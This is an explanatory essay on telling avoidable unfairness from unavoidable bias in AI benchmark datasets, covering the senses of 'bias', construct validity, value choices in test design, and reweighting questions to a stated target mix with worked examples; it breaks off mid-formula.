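# Telling avoidable unfairness from unavoidable bias in AI evaluation datasets

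## What a test set is and what counts as bias in it

A test set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, used to measure or compare AI models. Every test set is slanted in some way because someone chose its questions, accepted answers and scoring method. Some slants are flaws that the makers could have removed. Others are unavoidable because any choice would introduce some slant, and the makers can only disclose them. Telling the two apart is harder because specialists use the word "bias" in several conflicting senses.

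A small invented example will help. Suppose a test called World Facts has 100 short questions, such as "What is the capital of Kenya?", and an answer key, meaning the answers that count as correct. The scoring rule gives one point for an answer that matches the key and nothing otherwise. A model's score is its average over the 100 questions, and a public table ranks the models by score. Eighty questions concern Europe and North America, and twenty concern everywhere else. Two models take the test:

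| Model | Europe and North America | Everywhere else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 84% |
| B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75% |

Model A ranks first.

Real test sets have much the same parts. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public ranking. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a model must identify. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it. The training portion is optional. Orr and Kang (2024) quote a definition that requires only test data, a metric, and a community of researchers who have adopted that data and metric as a shared way to compare methods.

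The 100 questions stand in for knowledge of the world, which nobody can observe directly. Measurement specialists use the term "construct" for the ability or trait that a test's makers want to measure, such as reasoning or political lean. The claim links the score to the construct. It is a written statement of what a score means, for which uses and for which people. Suppose the makers of World Facts claim that the score gives the share of questions about the world that a model answers correctly, with the two regions counting equally. That equal split is the test's target mix, and the actual questions do not follow it.

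### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is the difference between the score a model would get on average, if the makers built the test many times over in the same way, and the value that the score should estimate. For a model f:

bias(f) = E[S(f)] − θ(f)

Here S(f) is the score, E[S(f)] is its average over those repetitions, and θ(f) is the value named in the claim. If the percentages in the table are the models' true success rates, then θ for Model A is half of 95% plus half of 40%, or 67.5%. Its score is 84%, so its bias is +16.5 points. For Model B, θ is 75% and the bias is zero. The skewed set of questions therefore puts Model A ahead of Model B, even though Model B has the higher θ.

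Bias in this sense differs from random error, which comes from having few questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a score is a sound estimate of how a model would do on new cases: the test data must be independent of the models (nobody trained on the questions), the questions must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Meeting the third condition reduces only random error. A version of World Facts with 10,000 questions in the same 80/20 mix would have little random error but the same bias.

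In the moral or legal sense, bias is an unjustified disadvantage to a person or group. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace its use for computers to Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 applied the word to systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. The concern is older in human testing. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers began to ask whether school and employment tests broke the new law. T. Anne Cleary gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She called a test biased for a subgroup if a regression line shared by all groups, used for example to predict college grades from admission scores, gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for the subgroup's members. Her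 definition is statistical, but she added that the word may suggest "unfair" when the predictions are too low, and the two senses have been confused since.

Bias can also simply mean a leaning. People can call a friend "a bit biased" about their new haircut without accusing the friend of anything. A science test with more biology than chemistry is biased towards biology in this sense, and whether that is a mistake or a wrong depends on what the test is for.

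AI researchers often switch between these senses without saying so. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), a literature review, found both a technical conception (persistent divergence from accuracy) and a social one (unequal or unfair outcomes for groups), with no overarching framework. According to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), Ghosh and Wilson looked at 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 82% gave no working definition of the term.

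### Why biased and unfair are different things

A measure can be statistically biased and still be fair to everyone. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by about five years' worth of progress in the field, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report in *Datasets*. The old scores therefore overestimated accuracy on newly gathered images. But the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and the relationship between the two scores was almost linear. Someone who used the old test only to pick the better of two models would rarely have chosen the worse one, so no developer had much reason to call the test unfair.

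The algebra shows when this holds. The expected gap between two models' scores equals the true gap plus the difference between their biases:

E[S(A)] − E[S(B)] = θ(A) − θ(B) + bias(A) − bias(B)

If the biases are equal, they cancel, but in World Facts they are unequal, so the ranking is wrong. How often biases cancel in real tests is an empirical question, and the evidence from image recognition is fairly reassuring. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a dataset called ImageNot, which researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they retrained the main models of the ImageNet era on it, they got the same ranking. We can infer little from this about tests in other fields, or about models whose strengths differ by language or region.

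In *Defining bias in AI-systems*, Lindloff and Siegert (2025) describe the opposite case, a model that is unbiased but unfair. They imagine a model that predicts children's development for use in designing a school curriculum. Its training data covers every child in the world, so no group is over- or underrepresented. The resulting curriculum still holds a physically disabled boy and a selectively mute girl to the same pace as everyone else, which most people would call unfair. Lindloff and Siegert conclude that the problem in such cases is discrimination, by which they mean treating people differently, or failing to, on grounds that have nothing to do with the task. Fairness may even require unequal treatment where needs differ, which is why the paper is subtitled "Biased models are fair models".

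The same thing can happen with a test set. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's patients speak a minority dialect, and that the questions in a test match the patients exactly. A model that is right 98% of the time for the majority and 40% of the time for the minority scores about 95%. That score is an unbiased estimate of average accuracy, but a hospital that buys the model because of it gives one patient in twenty a system that is wrong more often than right. Similarly, Suresh and Guttag (2019) note in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a model may be much less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of its training data, even if the sample is perfectly proportional. One could reply that only the hospital's use of the score is unfair. The psychologist Robert Thorndike made roughly this argument in 1971, when he said that judgements of fairness should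 be about how test scores are used. This is a good reason to include the intended uses in the claim.

### Biased by which standard?

In all three senses, bias is a departure from a standard, which may be a true value, a rule of equal treatment or an even balance. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias in its most neutral sense as systematic deviation from a norm or standard, and observe that the same code for predicting student success could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) likewise prefers a reference standard to an objective truth, because labels are often subjective and notions of correctness vary with context.

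Calling a test biased is therefore incomplete without naming the standard it departs from. Suresh and Guttag describe an image search for "CEO" at a time when 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women. A results page could show 5% women to match the facts or 50% to give equal representation, but it couldn't do both, and the data alone can't determine which standard should take priority.

Waters and Honenberger (2024) argue in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that defining bias as "deviation from a standard" is too broad, because burglary deviates from a legal standard but isn't a bias. Following Thomas Kelly, they define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. A biased coin, for example, breaks the symmetry between heads and tails. They sort AI biases into error biases (the system misrepresents its target), inequality biases (it treats groups or data points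 differently) and process biases (it departs from an ideal way of reasoning). Some of these biases are useful. For example, a hospital should give more resources to patients at higher risk, even though this breaks a rule of equal shares. Others are necessary, because a learning system with no basis for preferring one generalization over another cannot predict anything beyond its data. They therefore ask anyone who alleges bias to say which symmetry is broken and why that is good or bad in that case.

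Many specialists use the word differently, to mean a fault, which makes "good bias" nearly a contradiction. A glossary from National Academies Press defines bias in a test as a systematic error in a score, usually one that favours one group. *Bias by Design?* (2025) collects definitions of bias, one of which equates bias in AI with unfair favouritism. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) has two entries for bias: systematic error in a score, and flaws in what a test covers that affect groups differently.

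Warne, Yoon and Price (2014), in *Exploring the Various Interpretations of "Test Bias"*, take a position in between. They treat test bias as a purely technical term, distinct from unfairness, and accept that a test with no statistical bias may still strike some people as unfair. They also hold that a test must be free of bias before it can be fair. This conflicts less with the ImageNet case than it seems to, because they count a test as biased when its scores mean different things for different groups. An error that lowers every model's score alike does not do that, so it is not test bias on their definition. The disagreement is largely about the word, and mostly goes away once people name the standard. From here on, "bias" means a systematic departure from a named standard, which may or may not be an error or a wrong.

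People can still disagree about whether a test is biased after they name their standard, because reasonable standards can conflict. Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people a test selects to people who would succeed should be the same for every group. As Hutchinson and Mitchell explain, Darlington showed in 1971 that a test normally cannot satisfy both this rule and Cleary's. It can do so only if it predicts perfectly or if success is uncorrelated with group membership.

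### Avoidable unfairness and unavoidable bias

This suggests two working terms. Avoidable unfairness is a departure from what the makers claim about the test. It disadvantages someone, and the makers could remove it with reasonable effort and without settling a contested question. Unavoidable bias is a leaning that the makers can swap for another but cannot remove, because anyone who builds a test must make the choice that causes it. The two terms draw on measurement theory, philosophy and machine learning, and no professional body has adopted them as a standard. The Glossary of Education Reform's *Test Bias* entry is a loose precedent. It says that some bias and unfairness in testing may be unavoidable, but does not separate the two.

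World Facts contains both avoidable unfairness and unavoidable bias. Its makers claimed a half-and-half mix of questions but wrote an 80/20 one. This is avoidable unfairness because they could add questions or reweight the existing ones, and doing so wouldn't conflict with anyone's values. The choice of a half-and-half mix is unavoidable bias because the makers have to pick some mix, and the winner depends on which they pick. Weighting by population would give Europe and North America well under half of the questions, while weighting by where a product's customers live might give them nearly all. Model B scores 75% under any mix, and Model A overtakes it once Europe and North America count for more than about 64% of the total.

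These terms don't cover every case neatly. A wrong answer in the key that lowers every model's score by one point should be fixed, but it disadvantages nobody. A test may serve speakers of a small language poorly because its makers cannot find anyone to write the questions, and then the remedy is probably to make a narrower claim about what the test measures. Deciding what counts as "reasonable cost" or "contested" also takes judgement, and it is harder in tests of a model's own political views. Makers might also use "unavoidable" as an excuse. Waters and Honenberger warn against concluding that a particular bias, with its direction and size, is necessary just because some bias of that kind is.

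### Who a skewed test harms

An unfair entrance exam harms the person who takes it, but an unfair AI test harms people who never saw the questions, because the test-taker is a program.

A test set can harm users when it leaves out what they need. TIMIT, a speech dataset from the late 1980s, has recordings of 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Seventy per cent were men, 578 were White and 26 were Black. A speech recognizer could have failed on every Black speaker and lost only about four percentage points. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that early recognizers did show large demographic and racial differences in performance, though TIMIT supplied training data as well as test data, so these differences can't be attributed to the test alone. Suresh and Guttag explain that developers work to raise their scores, so an unrepresentative benchmark encourages models that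 serve only part of the population.

Biased tests also hurt developers, such as the makers of Model B, which ranks second despite being better at what the test is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. A test presented as a measure of facts about the world, but made up mostly of Western facts, favors models with the same skew. A low rank alone is not evidence of bias. Warne and colleagues point out that tenured professors should score higher than overworked medical interns on a test of job satisfaction, and that a test showing no gap would be suspect.

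Buyers and regulators rely on scores because they cannot test every model themselves. A company in Nairobi that picks Model A for its 84% score gets a product that correctly answers 40% of questions about its part of the world. Public bodies face the same problem with higher stakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark that policymakers might use to choose a model. They argue that the scores justify such a choice only if they reflect the consequences of the decisions people will base on the forecasts where the model is deployed.

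## Stating what the test claims to measure, and the choices no test can avoid

The case against World Facts depends on its written claim that the two regions count equally. Without that claim, nobody could say whether 80 questions about Europe and North America are too many. For a test of European and North American geography, 80 would be too few. People who build or judge a test set therefore need a written claim about what it measures before they count questions.

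*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark's makers want to measure. On this definition, a test is valid only for particular claims, and the same questions can support one claim and be useless for another.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, asks authors to state how to interpret the score, which population it covers, how to run the test and what decision it is for before they treat a gap between two scores as a gap in ability. The makers of World Facts might write a statement like this, which a critic can check phrase by phrase: "The score estimates the share of short factual questions about countries, asked in English and without web access, that a model answers correctly. Questions about Europe and North America count for half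 of the score. It is meant for comparing models for general reference work, not for testing reasoning."

Designers should start with a test's intended uses. *ECBD* (2024), a design method for language benchmarks, has them decide on these before choosing which abilities to test. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guidance's first stage as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. Later checks also depend on knowing what a test is meant to cover. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether benchmarks with similar stated aims give similar results, using a set of 56, and calls a documented scope a prerequisite for such work. If two teams both say they test "reasoning" but mean different things, a low correlation between their tests doesn't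 show that either test has failed.

### From an idea to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels between an idea and a score, adapting a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The example below shows mathematical ability at each level. It resembles GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, but the score is invented.

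| Level | What it is | Mathematical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Mental arithmetic, textbook problems, proofs, asking fruitful questions |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to something observable | Solving grade-school word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic, as shown by correct final answers |
| Instrument | The materials and procedures that produce numbers | 1,000 such problems, an answer key, a rule that answers must match it exactly, and an average |
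| Measurements | The numbers | 912 correct answers, or 91.2% |

To reach the systematized concept, the makers must choose a definition and say what observable things indicate it. Even in mathematics, they could check whether the final answer is right, whether each step is right, or whether any steps are redundant. A model that gets the right answer through a false step passes only if the steps don't count. The makers then build the instrument, and before applying it, they must say which population of problems the set represents and how they drew from it. Wallach and colleagues warn that without a stated population, nobody should expect the results to hold beyond the questions in the set.

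Separating the levels also separates disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. A mathematician who objects that word problems aren't real mathematics is disputing the definition, while a developer who objects that the scoring rule rejects "0.5" where the key has "1/2" is disputing the instrument. Faults in the instrument are usually avoidable, because the makers can see from the definition what a repair would look like. Disputes about definitions more often concern unavoidable choices. The benchmark MATH started from "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, and neither choice was a mistake. Still, some definitions have obvious gaps. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a measure of text that demeans social groups, whose list of language patterns leaves out common slurs, which the makers could add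 without settling any deep question.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often build a test without first defining the concept it is meant to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, came with only a loose definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding of the word, and could disagree about whether a true generalization about a group counts as one.

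Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, show what a definition of a contested idea can look like. On their account, a system h treats people fairly if, for every d and any two values s and s′,

F^h(b | s, d) = F^h(b | s′, d)

Here b is the harm or benefit a person receives, d is the set of features that justify different treatment, s is the set of features that do not, and F^h is the distribution of b. People with the same d should face the same distribution of outcomes whatever their s. The equation does not specify which features belong in d. People will disagree about that, but they can at least see where they disagree.

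Once a test has produced scores, its makers can use them to check their claim about what it measures. Scores on a mathematics test should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and not with factors unrelated to mathematics. Wallach and colleagues cite a case where results correlated with how often specific numbers appeared in a system's training data, which is evidence that the scores did not measure reasoning alone.

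Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers still report scores as if they were abilities. Kearns proposes estimating an ability from many benchmarks together so that their separate errors average out. This only works for independent errors. If every benchmark consists of English exam problems, averaging more of them won't remove the bias they share. A combined score is also hard to interpret. In Kearns's analysis, standard factor models, which look for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, produced a dominant factor that seemed to be mostly a stand-in for model size.

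### How often makers state a claim

Bean and colleagues checked how well published benchmarks do all this. They began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened these for relevance, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

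Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. Reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of all the articles therefore had either a contested definition or none. The paper's appendix has slightly different counts (225 contested and 203 widely agreed), so it is safer to say that about half of the definitions were contested. A term like "harmlessness" may have only contested definitions, so using one isn't a fault in itself. Bean and colleagues advise test makers in that position to pick one definition and say what it excludes. A missing definition is easier to avoid, because a definition takes only a paragraph to write.

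The reviewers also found that in 12.3% of cases the makers chose questions entirely by convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark made from them would not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot easily tell a real difference from luck.

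*The Benchmark Trap* goes further than the figures support when it concludes from these gaps that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. Slightly more than half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and the lack of it in the others doesn't show that their tests are bad. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, despite some omissions. They ask for more clarity when people extend its results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

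They also found that 435 benchmarks came with claims that fit the scope of the makers' own definition, and only 18 did not. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a vague definition is easy to stay within. If a benchmark's makers define reasoning as "solving complex problems", for example, almost any claim about reasoning will fit.

The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, and a single main reviewer coded most articles. When two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review's percentages are probably roughly right, but the exact figures are uncertain.

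### The choices that remain

However well a test's makers state what it claims to measure, the test will still have some bias, because they have to choose its topics, language, difficulty, standard for a good answer and weighting. They may make these choices without noticing.

GLUE, a benchmark for "general language understanding" whose leaderboard opened in 2018, illustrates how a test's topics are chosen. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, recount that its makers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and cut them down to eight or nine tasks, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. The final set has nothing on pragmatics, the study of how context changes what people mean. The makers could have thought pragmatics important and still left it out, because no suitable task survived the cuts.

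GLUE is also entirely in English, although its name refers only to "language". Language affects even image tests. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that searching for images in Hindi would have given ImageNet's makers very different pictures of a "wedding" and of "spice".

A test's difficulty is also a choice. GLUE excluded tasks on which models already did well, so its scores cover only what was hard for AI at the time. That makes sense for a research competition but less sense for a test for buyers, who also want to know whether a model still fails at easy things. If nobody sets a level of difficulty, the question writers will rely on their own sense of what is hard. And if nobody defines a good answer, annotators will apply their own standards, as the crowdworkers did with stereotypes.

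Weighting is the easiest choice to overlook because a plain average doesn't look like a choice. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, has four question-answering tasks, two inference tasks, one on word meanings and one on what pronouns and similar phrases refer to. Its headline score is the average over the eight tasks, so question answering makes up half of it. A model that scores 90 on every question-answering task and 60 on everything else would average 75, but it would average 67.5 if the four kinds of task counted equally. Makers can choose not to publish a total, but then readers must do the weighting themselves.

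Drawing questions at random keeps a test's makers from favouring particular questions within a population, but they still have to choose the population. A random sample of web pages has the web's mix of topics and languages, and a random sample of textbook problems has the textbook authors' mix.

Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that adding rooms would not help, and that benchmark makers should stick to concrete, well-scoped tasks. The trouble with general benchmarks is less their size than the lack of any definition of what they sample. Pollsters can describe a whole country with a thousand interviews because they know who counts as a resident. Nobody has a comparable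 list of everything that belongs to "language understanding" or to "the entire world of objects", which is what a creator of ImageNet said the project tried to map, though about 45% of its images came from the United States.

### Whether a test can be free of values

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that value-neutral benchmarks are neither possible nor desirable. Value-neutral research, as the paper uses the term, relies only on epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, which help people find the truth. It keeps ethical, social and political values out of scientific reasoning.

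The argument starts from IQ tests. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling someone intelligent both describes what they can do and praises them for it. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence therefore partly means deciding which abilities deserve praise. AI benchmarks likewise both report what a model does and rank it as better or worse.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find values in three parts of benchmark design. The first is the choice of tasks. Nobody can test everything, so the makers choose according to what they want AI to be good at. The second is the standard of validity. A good score should predict something outside the test, and the makers must decide which outside results matter enough to predict. The third is the effect of benchmarks on research. Popular benchmarks draw money and effort towards the methods that already do well on them. Neural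 networks have received far more of both than some rival methods, so comparing methods as they stand is different from comparing them after equal investment, and the facts alone don't determine which comparison to make.

Some psychologists have tried to avoid such problems by replacing intelligence with Spearman's g, a hidden statistical factor that accounts for how people's scores on different mental tasks rise and fall together. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only the most general level of ability, and that people care about it because it predicts things they value, such as health and success at school. Much the same is true of hidden factors in AI scores, which also depend on which benchmarks the researcher includes.

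Neutrality would be undesirable even if it were possible, because researchers should demand stronger evidence when a wrong result could hurt people, and the worse the harm, the stronger the evidence should be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. The stakes can be high for AI benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act gives them a role in classifying general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. Makers who are open about their values also help users choose a suitable test. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li praise HELM, a large benchmark suite, because its makers present their choice of tasks as a value judgement and list what is missing. The temptation to overclaim remains, however. *ECBD* quotes HELM's aim to "assess language models in their totality".

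The point about choosing tasks is persuasive, but Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li define ethical values very broadly, as considerations about which actions or outcomes are more worth pursuing. On that definition, almost any deliberate choice is an ethical one, including a researcher's choice of a task because it might reveal how models learn. Someone who uses "ethical" more narrowly can agree that a test needs a purpose but deny that the purpose must be moral or political. Telling flaws from unavoidable leanings requires only the weaker conclusion that a test's makers must choose its purpose, because they cannot derive one from the data.

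Eriksson and colleagues also reviewed about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks and take their findings as support for the view that no benchmark is neutral. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they set out to collect criticism, starting from well-cited critiques and following the citations.

### The counter-case of mathematics

Mathematics is the best candidate for a neutral test. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on anyone's taste or politics. If a test consists of 200 theorems and each model's score is the number it proves, values have no obvious way to affect the score.

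Non-epistemic values hardly affect the test's verdicts. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that once researchers have answered the background questions, they should use only epistemic values to evaluate the research. Some choices about test conditions remain, such as how many attempts a model gets and whether a nearly complete proof earns any credit. The makers of GSM8K gave their own model a calculator, while Bean and colleagues would rather build such help into the benchmark so that scores don't depend on each tester's set-up. But makers can publish these conditions and apply them equally to every model.

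The choice of the 200 theorems is different. Competition problems require different skills from research problems, and requiring machine-checkable proofs favours branches of mathematics that people have already translated into the checker's language. The test also leaves out explaining a proof to a student and noticing which question is worth asking. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises this concern about tests of AI agents, which may cover only the part of an ability that is easiest to score automatically.

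How much the selection matters depends on the models. Let w_k be the share of theorems from topic k, and let p_k(A) and p_k(B) be the shares of those theorems that models A and B prove. The gap between their scores is

S(A) − S(B) = Σ w_k [p_k(A) − p_k(B)]

If A is ahead on every topic, every bracket is positive and A wins under any weights, so the defender of neutral tests is right about this case, at least for the topics on the list. If A is ahead in algebra and B in combinatorics, which one comes first depends on the weights, and the proof checker's results don't determine which weights to use.

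Scoring can be neutral even when the selection of questions isn't. In World Facts, for example, "Nairobi" is the correct answer for the capital of Kenya whatever one's politics, but the number of questions about Africa depends on what the test is for.

### One set of questions under two claims

Suppose someone writes 100 questions in English based on the history courses of US secondary schools. Seventy-five are about the United States, and 40 of those are about the American Civil War, which takes up 10% of the courses. They could publish the questions as a test of "general knowledge" or of "US secondary-school history".

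| Feature of the questions | As "general knowledge" | As "US secondary-school history" |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 concern the United States | Flaw | By design, if the courses have that mix |
| Nothing on science or art | Flaw | By design |
| All in English | Flaw if the claim covers other languages; otherwise a choice to disclose | By design, for courses taught in English |
| 40 of 100 concern the Civil War | Flaw | Flaw |

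A developer in India might have a model that knows a lot about Mughal history but little about the US Congress. It answers 55 questions correctly, while an American rival answers 85. If the test claims to measure general knowledge, the developer can fairly complain that its makers presented knowledge of one country as general knowledge when they could have written other questions. The developer can't fairly object to the American focus if the test claims only to measure knowledge of the US. The scores are the same under both claims, so narrowing a claim can sometimes repair a test without changing a question.

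The claims in a test's name and summary matter as well as those in its small print. SuperGLUE's makers said that their test was for English, but in 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on it and called this "an important milestone toward general AI", as Raji and colleagues report. Makers can't control every press release, but they do choose the test's name and the summary that most people read. If they call it "General Knowledge" and mention US schools only in an appendix, critics can reasonably judge it as a test of general knowledge.

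The narrow claim doesn't excuse the 40 questions on the Civil War either. The makers promised to follow the courses, and 40 is four times as many questions as the courses would justify. Anyone can check this by comparing the question count with the curriculum.

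## Checking whether the sample of questions matches the claim

Comparing the number of Civil War questions with the curriculum is a simple case of a check that works for any test set whose makers have stated a claim. The full check has six steps:

1. Name the target mix, meaning the share of the score that each topic, language or group should have under the claim.
2. Label every question by group.
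3. Compare each group's share of the questions with its share of the target mix.
4. Score every model separately on each group.
5. Reweight, by averaging the group scores according to the target mix instead of the question counts.
6. Recompute the uncertainty, which reweighting usually increases.

The first step takes the most thought. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) splits it into two questions: representative of what, and of whom? Its example is a model that reads street signs, which a developer wants to release in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. The "what" is every type of sign and its meaning, perhaps including old and new signs, urban and rural settings, and different lighting. The "whom" is the four countries. If all the test images came from the US, the developer would have no reason to expect the model to work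 in the UK, where signs follow a different standard.

Many dataset makers instead use whatever mix their source material contains. Bergman and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from the 2022 datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 34% built on or combined existing datasets, and 31% collected data from the web. An eighth made claims about representation, and a quarter about diversity.

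### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 850 questions on region A and 150 on region B, and its makers claim that the two regions count equally. Two models take the test:

| Model | Region A | Region B | Score as built (85/15) | Score at equal weights (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 84% | 70% |
| Y | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Each score is a weighted average, S = Σ q_j p_j, where q_j is the weight of group j and p_j is the model's accuracy on that group. Model X leads by four points under the dataset's actual weights, but trails by ten under the weights the dataset's makers claimed.

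Let a be region A's share of the score. Model X scores 90a + 50(1 − a) and Model Y scores 80 whatever a is, so the models tie at a = 0.75. Model X should rank first only if region A should count for more than 75%. People who disagree about the exact mix may therefore still agree on the winner. If every reasonable proposal gives region A between 40% and 60%, Model Y leads by 14 points at 40% and by 6 at 60%, and it leads everywhere in between because the gap changes linearly with a.

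The last step is to work out how far chance could have moved the new score. For one model, the variance of the reweighted score is

Var(S) = Σ q_j² p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j

where n_j is the number of questions in group j. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the same formula for the gap between two models, with the variance of the question-by-question differences in place of p_j(1 − p_j). For Model X:

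- As built: 0.85² × 0.09/850 + 0.15² × 0.25/150 = 0.000114, a standard error of about 1.1 points.
- At equal weights: 0.5² × 0.09/850 + 0.5² × 0.25/150 = 0.000443, a standard error of about 2.1 points.

The standard error nearly doubles because 150 questions now determine half of the score. Survey statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, 1/Σ(q_j²/n_j). Here it is 510, so the reweighted set is about as informative as 510 questions written in the right mix. This is still enough to settle the order of X and Y, because the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points even if we treat the two models' errors as unrelated.

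Hait points out that reweighting is a poor substitute for planning when the makers know the target mix in advance. With 500 questions on each region, the standard error of Model X's score would have been 1.3 points. The makers could also lower the standard error to 1.0 by writing 700 more questions on region B. The classical rule for dividing a fixed number of questions gives more to groups where results vary more. For Model X, that means a split of 375 and 625, but this lowers the standard error by less than a tenth of a point compared with an even split, and the best split would be different for Model Y.

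Reweighting needs no new model runs if someone has kept the score for each group of questions. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) corrected bugs in Enigmata, a dataset of tasks sorted into families, which slightly changed the mix of families. To make its older results comparable, the paper weighted the recorded accuracy on each family by that family's number of tasks in the corrected version, leaving out crosswords. It calls the comparison approximate because the older models never attempted the corrected tasks. Reweighting changes only how much each question counts, so it can't fix faults in the questions themselves.

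Questions can be grouped by difficulty as well as by region or topic. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) reworded existing prompts and had to drop those for which no rewording kept the meaning. This happened more often at some levels of difficulty than at others, which could have left the new set with too many easy questions. The paper therefore grouped the questions by difficulty and gave each level its original weight. It measured difficulty by averaging scores across all the models, so that one model's weaknesses would not make a question look hard.

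### Where the target mix comes from

The arithmetic above works for any mix, and the 1,000 answers give no reason to prefer one mix over another. Hait lists several possible bases for the weights, including population shares, how often people will use a system for each purpose, and policy priorities. A company with 90% of its customers in region A should prefer Model X, which would score 86 against Model Y's 80 when weighted to match those customers. A public body that serves both regions equally should prefer Model Y. As with World Facts, the mismatch with the claim is avoidable unfairness, and the choice of equal weights is unavoidable bias.

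A sample that matches population shares can still be a poor test of a model, as Bergman and colleagues show. Their example is a model that detects hate speech in Portuguese, which its developer wants to use worldwide. A random sample of Portuguese text from the web would be mostly Brazilian, and might contain too little from Angola or Mozambique to show whether the model works there. This matters because usage differs between countries. For example, a word that means a queue in Portugal is a slur in Brazil. The amount of text a test needs from each community therefore depends on how much usage differs between communities, as well as on their populations.

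This is a good objection to sampling by population, but a weaker one to weighting by population. Hait treats the two as separate decisions, in which the target mix defines what the score means and the sampling plan determines where to collect data. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a population and so gets 20 questions in a proportional set of 1,000. If a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error for that group is 11 points. The dataset's makers could write 200 questions for the group, which cuts the error to 3.5 points, and still count the group as 2% of the total. They would also need to publish its score separately, because a group with a weight of 2% barely affects the total score.

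Some researchers have tried to judge a test's balance without first choosing a mix. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony, which is high when a model performs about equally well across a test's subdomains and no few subdomains dominate. Let w_j be subdomain j's share of the questions, s_j the model's accuracy on it, μ the model's overall score, b a scale based on how much the accuracies vary, and k the number of subdomains. Then

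p_j ∝ w_j exp(−((s_j − μ)/b)²)

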